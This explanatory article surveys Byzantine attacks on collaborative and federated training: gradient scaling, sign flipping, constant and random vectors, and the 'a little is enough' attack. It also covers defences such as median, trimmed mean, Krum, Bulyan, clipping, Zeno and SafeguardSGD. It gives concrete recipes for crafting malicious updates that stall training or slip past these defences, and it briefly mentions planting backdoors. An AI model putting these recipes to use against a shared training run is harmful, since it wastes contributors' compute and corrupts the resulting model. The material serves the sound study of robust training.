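# Attacks that slow down or wreck collaborative training runs

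## How can one contributor harm a training run shared by many?

In collaborative training, many computers train one machine-learning model, often with different owners who do not know one another. Each computer does part of the arithmetic and sends in its result, and some combination of these results updates the shared model. Volunteers have pooled idle machines in this way, and in federated learning, phones or companies train a shared model without handing over their data. These runs are vulnerable because any contributor can send a wrong result, and checking a result generally means redoing the work.

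Computer scientists call a participant that may send anything "Byzantine", a term from early-1980s research on unreliable networks. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network delays and lopsided local data as causes of such behavior, alongside malice. But only a deliberate attacker can choose its error. Sabotaging a run means making it fail, stall or take longer. An attacker may instead plant a hidden backdoor, so that the model works normally until a chosen trigger appears.

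### One step of shared training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are. The gradient lists how steeply the loss rises with each parameter, so a small move against the gradient lowers the loss. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, set out one step of the shared version. A server sends the current parameters x_t to all n contributors. Contributor i draws a random sample of training data, computes the gradient g_i on that sample and sends it back. The server waits for all the gradients, combines them with an aggregation rule, and updates the model:

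x_{t+1} = x_t − γ · Agg(g_1, …, g_n)

Here γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. The usual aggregation rule is the plain average.

Each contributor computes its gradient from a small sample of data, so no gradient is exactly right. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) makes the standard assumption that an honest gradient is correct on average and that its mean squared distance from the true gradient is at most σ². The spread σ is called the gradient noise. Independent errors partly cancel, so the average of n honest gradients has a variance of at most (1/n²) × nσ² = σ²/n. This reduction in error is the main reason to use many contributors, since the typical error with a hundred is a tenth of the error with one.

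The same average offers no protection at all. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved it in one line. Suppose contributors 1 to n−1 are honest and their gradients add up to S, and the attacker would like the average to equal some vector U. It sends

g_n = nU − S

and the server computes (S + nU − S)/n = U. A weighted average fails in the same way unless the attacker's weight happens to be zero, and the server cannot set it to zero without knowing who the attacker is. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, from the same year, makes the same point: *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) notes that a single Byzantine failure can completely skew the average.

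In an invented example, a model has one parameter, and four honest contributors send gradients of 0.6, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. These add up to 4.2 and average 1.05, so the parameter should go down. An attacker wants the average to be −1, which would push the parameter up by about as much. It sends 5 × (−1) − 4.2 = −9.2, which makes the average of all five −1. Seeing the other four gradients lets the attacker set the average precisely, but without seeing them it could still send −1,000 and drag the average to about −199.

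### Rules that resist an outlier

The obvious fix is an aggregation rule that ignores extreme values. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two such rules, which work on each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the received values. If the honest values are 0.6, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 and the attacker sends −9.2, the median is 1.0, and it stays between 1.0 and 1.2 whatever the attacker sends. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. Dropping one value at each end removes −9.2 and the honest 1.4, leaving an average of (0.6 + 1.0 + 1.2)/3 ≈ 0.93. The attacker can only move this result between 0.93 and 1.2.

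Clipping leaves every contributor in the average but limits how loudly each one can speak. In the version that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, give for their benchmark of attacks and defences, the server shortens any update g longer than a threshold τ:

clip(g) = g · min(1, τ/‖g‖)

With τ = 1.5 the honest numbers pass unchanged, −9.2 becomes −1.5, and the average is (4.2 − 1.5)/5 = 0.54. The direction is right but the step is about half of what it should be. (Centred clipping, a later variant, measures the length from the previous aggregate instead of from zero.)

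Krum compares updates as whole vectors and keeps the one with the lowest score. An update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of updates and f is the number of attackers the organisers allow for. In the example n is 5 and f is 1, so two neighbours count, and Krum returns 1.2, whose neighbours 1.0 and 1.4 are each 0.2 away. Krum ignores more distant updates because Blanchard and colleagues showed that two attackers can together defeat a rule that counts distances to all the others. One sends a vector so remote that it moves the centre of the group away from the honest updates, and the other sends a vector at that new centre, which the rule then selects. Krum's guarantee holds only if n > 2f + 2. MultiKrum, which many practitioners prefer, averages several of the best-scoring updates.

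All of these rules limit the damage in one step, but none can remove it. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) measures a rule by its worst-case error, which is the squared distance between its output and the honest average, divided by the honest updates' own mean squared spread. The paper proves that with f attackers among n contributors, this ratio is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule that has a finite worst case. If δ = f/n is the attackers' share, this lower bound is δ/(1 − 2δ), which is one eighth when a tenth of the contributors are attackers and 2 when four tenths are. Even one eighth is large compared with the sampling error in an average of a hundred honest gradients, which is only a hundredth of their variance σ². At worst, then, attackers who make up a tenth of the contributors can undo much of the benefit of averaging so many gradients.

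### Divergence, slowdown and the error floor

A bounded error at each step can affect a whole run in three ways. The run can diverge, meaning that the loss grows without limit or the parameters become useless. It can slow down, reaching its target loss later than it would have without the attack. Or it can reach an error floor, a level it can't get below however long it trains. In the simplest case, this floor is the gradient size at which the attackers' contributions exactly cancel the honest ones.

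In the clipping example, an attack that at first only slows training can eventually stop it. Suppose the attacker sends −1.5 at every step, the most that clipping allows. Early on, when the honest gradients average 1.05, the aggregate is 0.54. The honest gradients shrink as training proceeds, but the attacker's does not. Once the honest gradients average 0.375, the four honest contributors supply a total of 4 × 0.375 = 1.5, which the attacker's −1.5 cancels, and the model stops moving. In general, if a fraction δ of contributors are attackers and each pushes directly against the gradient with an update of the maximum permitted length τ, the run stops at a gradient of δτ/(1 − δ), provided that the honest updates are short enough to escape clipping.

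Plain averaging has no such limit, so an attacker can easily make training diverge. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) shows the contrast in a simple classification problem where a tenth or a fifth of the machines were corrupted. The attacks included sending random gradients and sending gradients reversed and multiplied by five. Under median and trimmed-mean rules, the error fluctuated around a stable level, in practice an error floor, instead of drifting off.

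*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) splits the remaining error of an attacked run into two parts. One part, the "Byzantine error", persists even after infinitely many steps. The other shrinks with more training, and the attackers affect how fast. In the paper's analysis, the Byzantine error comes from differences between the honest contributors' data and disappears when all of them sample the same data.

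That last result depends on using a good enough method. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any method that ignores what each contributor sent in earlier steps can be left with an excess loss of order δσ²/μ, even when everyone samples the same data (μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum). The theorem covers the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. Noise hides a small push in any single step, but small pushes in a consistent direction add up. Larger samples help. By Blanchard and colleagues' rule, noise falls with the square root of the sample size, so doubling the sample halves σ², and with it this bound, but doubles the computation per step. Organisers can therefore lower the error floor by accepting a slower run, which is one reason to measure the slowdown itself.

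### Measuring the slowdown

The slowdown factor, which is not a standard term, is the number of steps needed to reach a given loss under attack, divided by the number needed without it. It can be measured in hours instead, and should be when a defence makes each step take longer. Measuring the full slowdown from the threat means comparing an attacked, defended run with an undefended run that has no attackers, because a defence may slow training by itself. For example, Karimireddy and colleagues give a skewed noise distribution whose mean is 1.5 and whose median is about 1.26, so a defence that uses the median gives the wrong value even without an attack.

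A slowdown factor also means little unless the target is stated. In the clipping example, suppose the loss is quadratic, with a gradient equal to the distance from the minimum, and that there is no noise and steps are small. If the gradient starts at 1.05, the lone attacker makes it take about 2.2 times as long to fall to 0.75, 2.8 times as long to fall to 0.5, and 4.3 times as long to fall to 0.4. Under this attack, the gradient never reaches 0.375 or anything lower.

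Theory gives a rough idea of the scale for real methods. When gradient noise dominates the cost, the lower bound of Shi and colleagues on the number of gradient computations, divided by its value with no attackers, comes to about

1/(1 − δ) + ρδn

where ρ measures how loose the aggregation rule is. The term 1/(1 − δ) is what the run would lose if the attackers merely sat idle. The other term grows with the number of contributors. With a hundred contributors, ten attackers and ρ = 1, the sum is about 11. The bound leaves out constant factors and concerns the worst problem and the worst attack, so this is an order of magnitude and not a forecast. Still, the pattern has support elsewhere. Yin and colleagues found that the best achievable error with a fixed amount of data per contributor scales as δ + 1/√n. Recruiting more people shrinks 1/√n and leaves δ where it was, if the newcomers include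 attackers in the same proportion.

Most experiments train for a fixed number of rounds and report the final accuracy, not the steps or hours taken to reach a target. Zhang and colleagues, whose benchmark covers 15 attacks and 17 defences in 2,040 settings, judge the attacks by final accuracy and, for backdoors, by how often the trigger works. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, "a little is enough" (an attack that hides within the variation among honest contributions) lowered average accuracy across the defences from 74.7 to 74.4 per cent when contributors had similar data and sent one gradient per round. This small drop could mean that the attack did almost nothing, or that it doubled the time to reach 70 per cent and the run caught up before the last round.

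A low score can also have several causes. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) compares three ways of turning the combined gradients into an update, under an attack that adapts to the run, and reports scores of 61.0, 10.9 and 4.4 per cent on a harder dataset with a hundred classes. These scores rank the methods clearly, but the run that scored 4.4 per cent could have diverged, got stuck at a floor, or needed more rounds, and an organiser would respond differently to each. The choice of measure matters especially for large language models, because their training usually ends when the money runs out, not when the loss flattens, so a slowdown means a worse model or a larger bill.

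### Where the updates meet

Using a central server, as all these examples do, is one of three common arrangements. It is simple and gives the organisers one trusted place to take a median or clip contributions. But all traffic passes through the server, and Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* that it eventually becomes overloaded as the number of contributors grows.

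Most large systems use all-reduce instead, in which the contributors average their gradients among themselves. In a variant called butterfly all-reduce, each of the n peers is responsible for one slice of the gradient. It collects that slice from every peer, combines the copies and sends the result back. The amount of data each peer transfers depends on the size of the model and hardly at all on n. Besides falsifying its own gradient, an attacker can also falsify the combined slice it sends back.

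Both arrangements require every contributor to hold the whole model. When a model is too large for that, pipeline training splits its layers into stages and gives each contributor one stage. Contributors then send each other activations on the forward pass and the gradients of those activations on the backward pass. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual aggregation rules do not apply to these signals, because they pass from one stage to the next without being averaged. A corrupted signal therefore enters the next contributor's computation directly, and the error may become obvious only several stages later, where it can make an honest contributor look guilty.

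### What the attackers are allowed to do

Results depend heavily on assumptions, and papers that appear to disagree have often just given their attackers different powers. The clearest example is δ, the share of contributors who are hostile. Any aggregation rule needs an honest majority, and Krum needs slightly more. Experiments often set δ near that limit. Xie and colleagues used 12 hostile contributors out of 25 to attack the median and 11 out of 25 to attack Krum. Success at that level proves that a defence can break, but it is weak evidence about a run in which one contributor in a hundred is hostile.

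Many papers also assume that attackers can collude and can see everything, including the honest gradients of the current step. Gorbunov and colleagues hide only the honest peers' private keys and the workings of the shared random number generator from attackers. Dolatabadi and colleagues at first rule out collusion and later relax that assumption. Assuming that attackers see everything is cautious when there is a central server, because contributors then have no need to see one another's updates. It is more realistic under butterfly all-reduce, where every peer receives a slice of everyone's gradient. Some attacks don't need this access, such as reversing one's own gradient or sending random numbers.

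It matters a great deal whether contributors' identities stay fixed during a run. Xie and colleagues allow a different set of attackers at each step, while Karimireddy and colleagues fix the set for the whole run. Karimireddy and colleagues note that otherwise their lower bound would apply to every method, including those that keep records, because a record is useless if an attacker can change identity. Open runs face this problem in Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many contributors. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants beforehand, which works for a consortium but less well for a project whose appeal is that anyone may join.

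The last assumption is that honest contributors all sample the same data. Their gradients then differ only by noise, so a strange gradient is at least grounds for suspicion. If their data differ, an honest contributor with unusual data looks much like an attacker. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore require a public dataset that everyone can draw on. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, which used handwritten digits and one gradient per round, the median's accuracy across the attacks that tamper with updates averaged 91.9 per cent when contributors' data were alike and 52.3 per cent when the data differed.

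## What do scaled, reversed and random updates do, and how easily are they seen?

In the crudest attacks, an attacker multiplies its own gradient by a large number, reverses its sign, or does both. It can also skip computing the gradient and send a constant vector or random numbers. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) lists the tests of five earlier defences, four of which were tested against reversed, constant or random vectors.

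### Reversal under a plain average

Suppose that attackers make up a share δ of the contributors and that each sends −λ times its own gradient. Every contributor's gradient equals the true gradient g on average, so the expected result of plain averaging is

(1 − δ)g + δ(−λg) = (1 − δ(1 + λ))g

With λ = 1 (sign flipping), each attacker cancels one honest contributor, leaving a fraction 1 − 2δ of the step. Four attackers out of 10 leave one fifth of it, and 7 out of 16 leave one eighth. The step shrinks to zero at λ = (1 − δ)/δ, and any larger λ makes the loss rise. The table applies the formula to a few cases, with negative numbers where the loss rises.

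| Attackers' share δ | Step left at λ = 1 | Step left at λ = 5 | λ at which the step vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 99 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 9 |
| 20% | 0.60 | −0.20 | 4 |
| 40% | 0.20 | −1.40 | 1.5 |

Experiments match the formula's prediction of where the danger begins. In *Zeno*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) trained an image classifier with 20 contributors, some of which sent reversed gradients. They were surprised that plain averaging did well with 8 attackers, but it diverged with 12. The formula gives 0.2 of a step with 8 attackers and −0.2 with 12.

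In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020), 4 of 10 contributors multiplied their gradients by −5, timing the attack so that an older defence failed to catch them. By the formula, such a run climbs the loss 1.4 times as fast as it should descend. When the attack began in the first half of training, the model's parameters overflowed within one epoch (one pass through the training data). Late in training, when the learning rate was a hundredth of its starting value, the attackers needed two epochs to bring accuracy down to 11 per cent, about the level of guessing among ten classes, and accuracy never recovered above 40 per cent.

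### From a shorter step to a slower run

A step one fifth as long makes the run five times slower only under certain conditions, such as a quadratic loss with no noise and a small learning rate. If each honest step then removes 1 per cent of the remaining distance to the minimum, halving that distance takes 69 steps. If 4 of 10 participants flip the sign of their gradients, each step removes 0.2 per cent and halving the distance takes 346 steps. There is no error floor in this case, because the attackers' gradients shrink along with everyone else's.

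In this noiseless case, an organiser can undo the attack without noticing it, because a learning rate five times higher restores the original step exactly. Some optimisers, including the very widely used Adam, make most of this correction automatically. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its recent size, so a uniform factor of one fifth largely cancels. If the factor is negative, the same division makes the attack worse, because the run then moves towards higher loss at full speed however small the factor is. Raising the learning rate by hand is also risky. If the attackers go back to sending honest gradients, the step becomes five times too long and the run may diverge.

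Noise changes the calculation considerably. Reversing a gradient reverses its random error but doesn't shrink it, so the average still has a variance of σ²/n around a signal that is only one fifth as strong. Scaling the average back up to its proper length raises the variance to

σ² / (n(1 − 2δ)²)

If 4 of 10 contributors flip the sign of their updates, this variance is 2.5σ², which is worse than the σ² from one honest contributor alone. When noise limits training speed, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to this variance, so the slowdown factor approaches 25 and a higher learning rate no longer makes up for it.

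Noise this large is normal. Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues measured it while training an image network on batches of 128 pictures (*signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, 2018). From about the fortieth epoch to the end of the run, the noise in every gradient component was at least 0.87 times the size of the component itself.

### Constant and random vectors

If every attacker instead sends the same vector v at every step, the average is (1 − δ)g + δv, and the model stops moving where g = −δv/(1 − δ). This is the same error floor as in the clipping example, with the length of v in place of τ. If a tenth of the contributors send a vector as long as the gradient at the start of training, the gradient can't fall below one ninth of its starting size. Raising the learning rate doesn't help, because it scales the honest and false parts of the step by the same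 factor.

Random vectors have no preferred direction, so they neither reverse the run nor change where it settles. They shrink the expected step to 1 − δ of its normal size, as idle attackers would, and add noise. If the attackers' vectors are independent with mean squared length s², the variance of the average becomes ((1 − δ)σ² + δs²)/n. When a tenth of the contributors send random vectors ten times as long as the honest noise, this is about eleven times the normal variance. The organisers could keep such a run stable with a lower learning rate, but it would need more steps. Attackers who all send the same random vector do more damage, since their errors no longer cancel. They are also easy to spot, because two honest contributors with different samples practically never send identical vectors.

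### What a length check catches

A gradient's length is the easiest sign of tampering to check. A gradient multiplied by a hundred stands out in a single step, and clipping removes most of its effect even if nobody looks for it. But flipping a gradient's sign leaves its length unchanged, so no check on length can detect it. Xie and colleagues say plain averaging withstood their 8 sign-flipping attackers because the false gradients were no larger than the honest ones, so the honest majority outweighed them.

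Checking the length of gradients matters most against small groups of attackers. Attackers who make up 1 per cent of a run must send reversed gradients 99 times the normal length to stall a plain average. If they keep to the normal length, reversal shortens each step by 2 per cent, which few organisers would notice or need to notice.

### Why one step may not reveal a reversed gradient

Noise can hide a reversed gradient, which would stand out immediately if honest gradients all agreed. If the noise σ is ten times the length of g, two honest gradients typically lie 14.1 times the length of g apart, and an honest and a reversed one 14.3 times. Ordinary variation in the noise can easily be larger than that difference. Single parameters are no more informative. If the noise in one component is Gaussian and ten times the size of the component, an honest contributor gets its sign wrong 46 per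 cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a contributor who reverses the gradient.

Zeno, the defence that Xie and colleagues proposed, checks direction by trying out each update on a few test examples held by the server. An update u receives the score

f_r(x) − f_r(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

where f_r is the loss on the test examples. The first two terms measure how far the update would lower that loss, and the last one penalises long updates. The server averages the updates with the best scores. With only 4 test examples per step, Zeno kept a run from diverging even when 12 of its 20 contributors sent reversed gradients.

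Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested Zeno with 10 test examples and 10 contributors, 4 of whom reversed their gradients. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 22.4 per cent, although a plain average of all ten gradients reached 81.4 per cent. They attribute this to having too few test examples to show whether a noisy gradient has the right sign. Zeno's score depends mainly on how well an update agrees with the gradient of the test examples, which, like an honest update, is g plus noise. When both are mostly noise, a chance disagreement can outweigh the g they share, and the reversed update then scores better than the honest one.

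The size of the test sample can't be the whole explanation, because the successful experiment used a smaller one. The contributors' own samples differed more. Each contributor computed its gradient from 100 pictures in the first experiment and from 10 in the second, so by the square-root rule, the updates Zeno scored were probably about three times as noisy in the second. The two teams also trained different networks, and neither isolated the effect of the contributors' sample size, so the smaller samples are a likely but unproven cause.

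### Disagreement over many steps

Adding up each contributor's gradients over time separates honest contributors from those sending reversed gradients. The noise in a sum grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the gap between an honest sum and a reversed one grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the noise in each gradient is ten times the length of g, and g stays roughly steady, the gap matches the noise after about 50 steps and increasingly exceeds it after that.

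Allen-Zhu and colleagues built their defence, SafeguardSGD, on this difference. At step 150 of their sign-flipping test, honest contributors' sums were at most 6.9 from a typical contributor's, while an attacker's could be more than 11 away. By then the server had identified all four attackers, less than a third of the way through the first of 140 epochs. Constant vectors should be at least as easy to find this way, since they add up without noise. Random vectors of normal length are harder to find, because their sums also grow only with the square root of the number of steps, but they do less harm.

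Attackers can avoid this check by shrinking their reversed gradients. When the gradients were scaled to 0.6 of their normal length, SafeguardSGD caught none of the attackers. By the formula, this attack cuts the step to 0.36 of its normal length, and accuracy fell from 91.7 to 89.3 per cent. Allen-Zhu and colleagues reported the best result from three starting learning rates, the highest four times the lowest, so their tuning may have hidden part of the slowdown.

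### Counting only signs

A server can also make scaling pointless. In signSGD with majority vote, each contributor sends only the sign of each component of its gradient. For every parameter, the server takes the sign that most contributors sent and moves the parameter by a fixed amount in the opposite direction. An attacker that multiplies its gradient by a million still has one vote per parameter. Similarly, a server can divide every update by its own length before averaging, so that a reversal with any λ has the same effect as one with λ = 1.

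Neither method removes the damage from plain flipping. Bernstein and colleagues proved that majority vote still converges when fewer than half of the contributors are hostile, but the noise term in their bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2δ), where δ is the hostile fraction. With 4 attackers among 10 contributors, that factor is 5. The term otherwise falls with the square root of the number of contributors, so its value for these ten is the same as for 0.4 of an honest contributor. The variance calculation for plain averaging also gives 0.4.

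The proof assumes that noise is symmetric around the true gradient. If a component is measured as 50 a tenth of the time and −1 otherwise, its true value is 4.1, but nine votes in ten are negative, so the model moves the wrong way even without an attacker. The proof also assumes "blind" attackers, who choose how to distort a gradient before seeing it. Attackers who know the true direction can do far more damage, because they can all vote against it while the honest votes are nearly evenly split. With Gaussian noise ten times the size of the component, honest contributors vote correctly 54 per cent of the time, and the expected majority becomes wrong if a little over 7 per cent of contributors are such attackers.

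### How the visible attacks rank

In *ByzShield*, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy (2020) compared reversed gradients, constant vectors and "a little is enough" (ALIE) on CIFAR-10. They called ALIE the most sophisticated attack in the literature for runs with a central server, considered constant vectors powerful too, and ranked reversal as the weakest of the three. All the defences they compared coped well with small numbers of reversing attackers. Against signSGD, they used constant vectors instead of reversed gradients, because flipping signs hardly changes the overall distribution of gradients when the noise is symmetric.

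This ranking holds for particular defences, and reversed updates can still break a defence that the attackers understand. DETOX, an earlier scheme, gives the same work to every machine in a group and takes a majority vote within each group. With 25 machines in five groups, 9 attackers who knew which machines were in each group could control three of the groups. They then controlled the median of the five results, and kept accuracy at 10 per cent by sending reversed gradients.

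ByzShield also duplicates work, but spreads the copies so that a given number of attackers wins fewer votes. With duplication, honest machines working on the same examples return the same gradient, so noise can't hide a reversed copy. But training takes much longer. When 3 of 25 machines sent ALIE updates, a full training run took 10.81 hours with ByzShield and 3.14 hours with an ordinary coordinate-wise median. If those 3 attackers had only flipped the signs of their updates, a plain average with no defence would have needed only about 1.3 times as many steps as an honest run, or 1.7 times if noise limited the speed of training.

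## How does "a little is enough" hide inside normal variation?

Honest gradients vary, and an attacker can hide a false update within that variation. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, asked how far a false update can be from the average before a defence rejects it, then had every attacker send an update about that far away, in the same direction, at every step. Earlier attackers had sent extreme updates, and the designers of defences had assumed that attackers would need to do so.

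### The recipe

The attack, ALIE for short, starts honestly. Each attacker computes a proper update from a proper sample of data. The attackers then pool these updates and work out, for each parameter j, the mean μ_j and the standard deviation σ_j, the usual measure of how widely values scatter around their mean. They agree on one number z, and all of them send the same vector, whose entry for parameter j is

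μ_j + z · σ_j

The attackers don't need to see anyone else's update. If all contributors sample the same data, the updates the attackers would compute honestly are a fair sample of everybody's. A small group gets only a rough estimate of the mean, though. With 12 attackers, the typical error is σ_j/√12, or about 0.29σ_j. In the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) complained that the paper didn't say whether the attackers in its experiments knew other contributors' data.

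The recipe does not depend on the loss. A standard deviation is never negative, so the false update pushes every parameter upwards, whether or not it should go up. Some later versions subtract zσ_j instead, such as the one in *FedSECA* (2024), which proposes a defence. The push does harm because it is arbitrary and persistent. It is also larger than the attack's name suggests. Across all parameters, the shift has length zσ, where σ is the noise in the whole gradient. If that noise is ten times as long as the true gradient, a shift with z = 0.5 is five times as long.

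### Choosing z

The formula for z comes from the median. A minority of attackers can't fix the median alone, but they can if enough honest values happen to lie even further out than theirs. A majority of n contributors is ⌊n/2 + 1⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, so f attackers need

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

honest contributors on the far side. If honest values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), standard tables give the share Φ(z) of them that lie below μ_j + zσ_j. In their preprint, Baruch and colleagues take the largest z for which

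Φ(z) < (n − s)/n

"A Little Is Enough" gives an example in which 24 of 50 contributors are attackers. A majority is 26, so s, the number of honest contributors the attackers need, is 2. The fraction is 48/50 = 0.96, for which the normal distribution table gives z = 1.75. Every attacker reports a value 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and if two honest contributors report something higher, the false value becomes the median.

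But only 26 of the 50 contributors are honest, and the other 24 all sit at the same spot. On average, 4 per cent of 26 honest values, about one, lie beyond 1.75 standard deviations, and the attackers need two. The chance of at least two is about 28 per cent for each parameter at each step. Baruch and colleagues call their condition one that holds with high probability, which it doesn't here. A better fraction leaves the attackers out of the count:

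Φ(z) < (n − f − s)/(n − f)

A NeurIPS reviewer restated the submitted version's formula in this form, and Zhang and colleagues give an equivalent one in their benchmark. For the example, it gives 24/26 = 0.923 and z = 1.43. On average, two honest values lie further out than this, but the chance that at least two do is only about 60 per cent.

The table applies both formulas to several cases. Its values of z are calculated rather than taken from the papers, except for the 1.75 and the last column.

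| Contributors | Attackers | Honest values needed further out | z by the preprint's formula | z counting honest contributors only | z in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.43 | none |
| 51 | 12 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.5 |
| 51 | 10 | 16 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 41 | 0.23 | 0.11 | none |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | none |

The experiments used shifts two to four times as large as the formula allows. Baruch and colleagues went up to z = 1.5 and describe this as leaving room for errors of estimation. But that room is measured from a limit of 1.75, which applies when nearly half the contributors are hostile, and in their runs fewer than a quarter were. With 12 attackers and z = 1.5, only about 2.6 of the 39 honest values lie further out than the false one, while the formula requires 14.

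The results therefore don't confirm the formula, but they don't depend on it either. The formula gives the furthest value that attackers can submit and still have it become the median. Going past that point doesn't weaken the attack when the median is used, because the median depends only on the order of the values. Twelve false values move it to about 0.4 whether they are at 1.5 standard deviations or 1,000. Under rules that average several values or select a whole update, the attack depends on whether the false values survive the selection, and at z = 1 they largely did.

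The formula gives a very small z when there are few attackers. If 10 in 100 contributors are hostile, z is between 0.11 and 0.23. If 2 in 10 are, the better version of the formula gives zero, so the attackers just send the honest average. *FedSECA* found that the computed z had little effect in a "cross-silo" setting, where a few organisations train together instead of a crowd. It therefore set z by hand, at 1 or above, according to how much it hurt an undefended run. In *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (2024), the trimmed mean and Krum lost significant accuracy on handwritten digits when 30 per cent of contributors attacked with z = 1.5, though both versions of the formula give less than 0.9 for that share. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) describes z as lying between 0 and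 1. Two tests of "ALIE" can differ severalfold in strength, so a result is hard to interpret if its z isn't reported.

### What the original experiments found

Baruch and colleagues trained two image classifiers with 51 contributors. One was a small network of about 80,000 parameters for the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the other was a network of about a million parameters for CIFAR-10. They first shifted every contributor's updates, with no defence in place, to find out how large a shift does damage.

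| Shift applied to all updates, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy on MNIST (%) | 96.1 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| Best accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | 59.6 | 28.4 | 20.9 | 17.5 |

Shifting updates by half a standard deviation is enough to halve the accuracy on CIFAR-10. Baruch and colleagues say the effect on MNIST is milder because the task is easier. Contributors' updates soon point in similar directions and vary less, so a shift of the same number of standard deviations is smaller in absolute terms.

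"A Little Is Enough" compared defences on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the contributors as attackers and z set to 1. Accuracy fell by 28 per cent under plain averaging, 45 per cent under a trimmed mean, 52 per cent under Bulyan (a combination of Krum and the trimmed mean) and 66 per cent under Krum alone. These must be relative falls, because accuracy without an attack was only 59.6 per cent. The runs therefore ended at roughly 43, 33, 29 and 20 per cent accuracy. The order was the same on MNIST with 12 attackers and z = 1.5.

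The network's 20 per cent accuracy under Krum is almost exactly what it scored when everybody's updates were shifted by one standard deviation, as one would expect if Krum picked the false update at nearly every step. Even with only 5 per cent of contributors hostile, accuracy under Krum fell by 33 per cent.

The larger shift probably caused most of the accuracy loss under Krum and Bulyan. In a companion experiment, attackers planted a backdoor but kept their false updates within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean, and both rules still reached about 54 per cent accuracy. The rules themselves therefore can't have lowered accuracy by much more than 5 points.

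Each figure is the best accuracy in a run of fixed length (400 epochs for CIFAR-10), so it doesn't show whether the attack stalled training or only delayed it. In theory, a stall seems more likely. Under plain averaging, the attack adds δzσ_j to every parameter at every step, which acts much like adding a constant vector. As long as the noise stays the same, this leaves an error floor where the gradient's length is δzσ.

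By contrast, in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, ALIE was among the three most damaging attacks on MNIST, but random vectors and sign flipping did more damage on CIFAR-10. A small z may explain part of this, since the formula as they state it gives only 0.16 for 4 attackers among 20. They also trained different networks, and a NeurIPS reviewer had already objected that the original claim was based on too little evidence, with only a few small models tested in a single fixed set-up.

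### Why averaging did best

Averaging dilutes the false updates. With 24 per cent attackers and z = 1.5, the average moves by 0.24 × 1.5 = 0.36 standard deviations, and in the CIFAR-10 test it moved by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Robust rules discard some values, and under ALIE most of those are honest, so the false ones make up a larger share of what is left.

The trimmed mean in these tests kept the n − 2f values closest to the median. With 10 attackers among 51 contributors, it keeps 31. The false values are one standard deviation from the honest mean, close enough to the median that it keeps all ten, while about twenty honest values further away are dropped. If the noise is normal, the result moves by about 0.5 standard deviations, two and a half times as far as the plain average. A trimmed mean that drops the ten highest and ten lowest values would move by about 0.3. On this calculation, the choice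 of variant matters quite a lot, although Baruch and colleagues treat the variants as equivalent under their attack.

Krum fails because the false update is more typical than any honest one. Each honest update has its own noise, so the squared distance between two of them is about 2σ². The false update has the shift but hardly any noise, so its squared distance from an honest update is about (1 + z²)σ². For any z below 1, it is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, and a single attacker can be enough. Colluders can use a larger z because their identical vectors are at distance zero from each other. By this arithmetic, 12 attackers among 51 could raise z to about 1.36. Baruch and colleagues report that Krum chose the false update even at 1.5, which average distances alone don't explain.

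Bulyan was meant to close a gap in Krum. Because Krum compares whole vectors, an attacker can put a large change into a single parameter without adding much to the total distance. Bulyan deals with this in two stages:

1. It runs Krum repeatedly, setting the winner aside each time, until it has selected n − 2f updates.
2. For each parameter separately, it averages the n − 4f selected values that lie nearest their median.

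The method needs at least 4f + 3 contributors to handle f attackers, so it can handle at most 12 among 51. At that limit, the first stage selects 27 updates and the second averages just three values. If Krum lets all 12 false updates through, they make up 44 per cent of the selected set, up from 24 per cent of all updates. If their values are identical and near the median, they can easily supply all three of the values that are averaged.

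An organiser still can't go back to plain averaging, because a single contributor can control the average. Baruch and colleagues suggest a hybrid attack in which one attacker sends an extreme vector in case the server averages, and the others use ALIE in case it doesn't. The organiser must choose an aggregation rule without knowing which attack is coming. Of the rules Baruch and colleagues tested, they recommend a variant of the trimmed mean.

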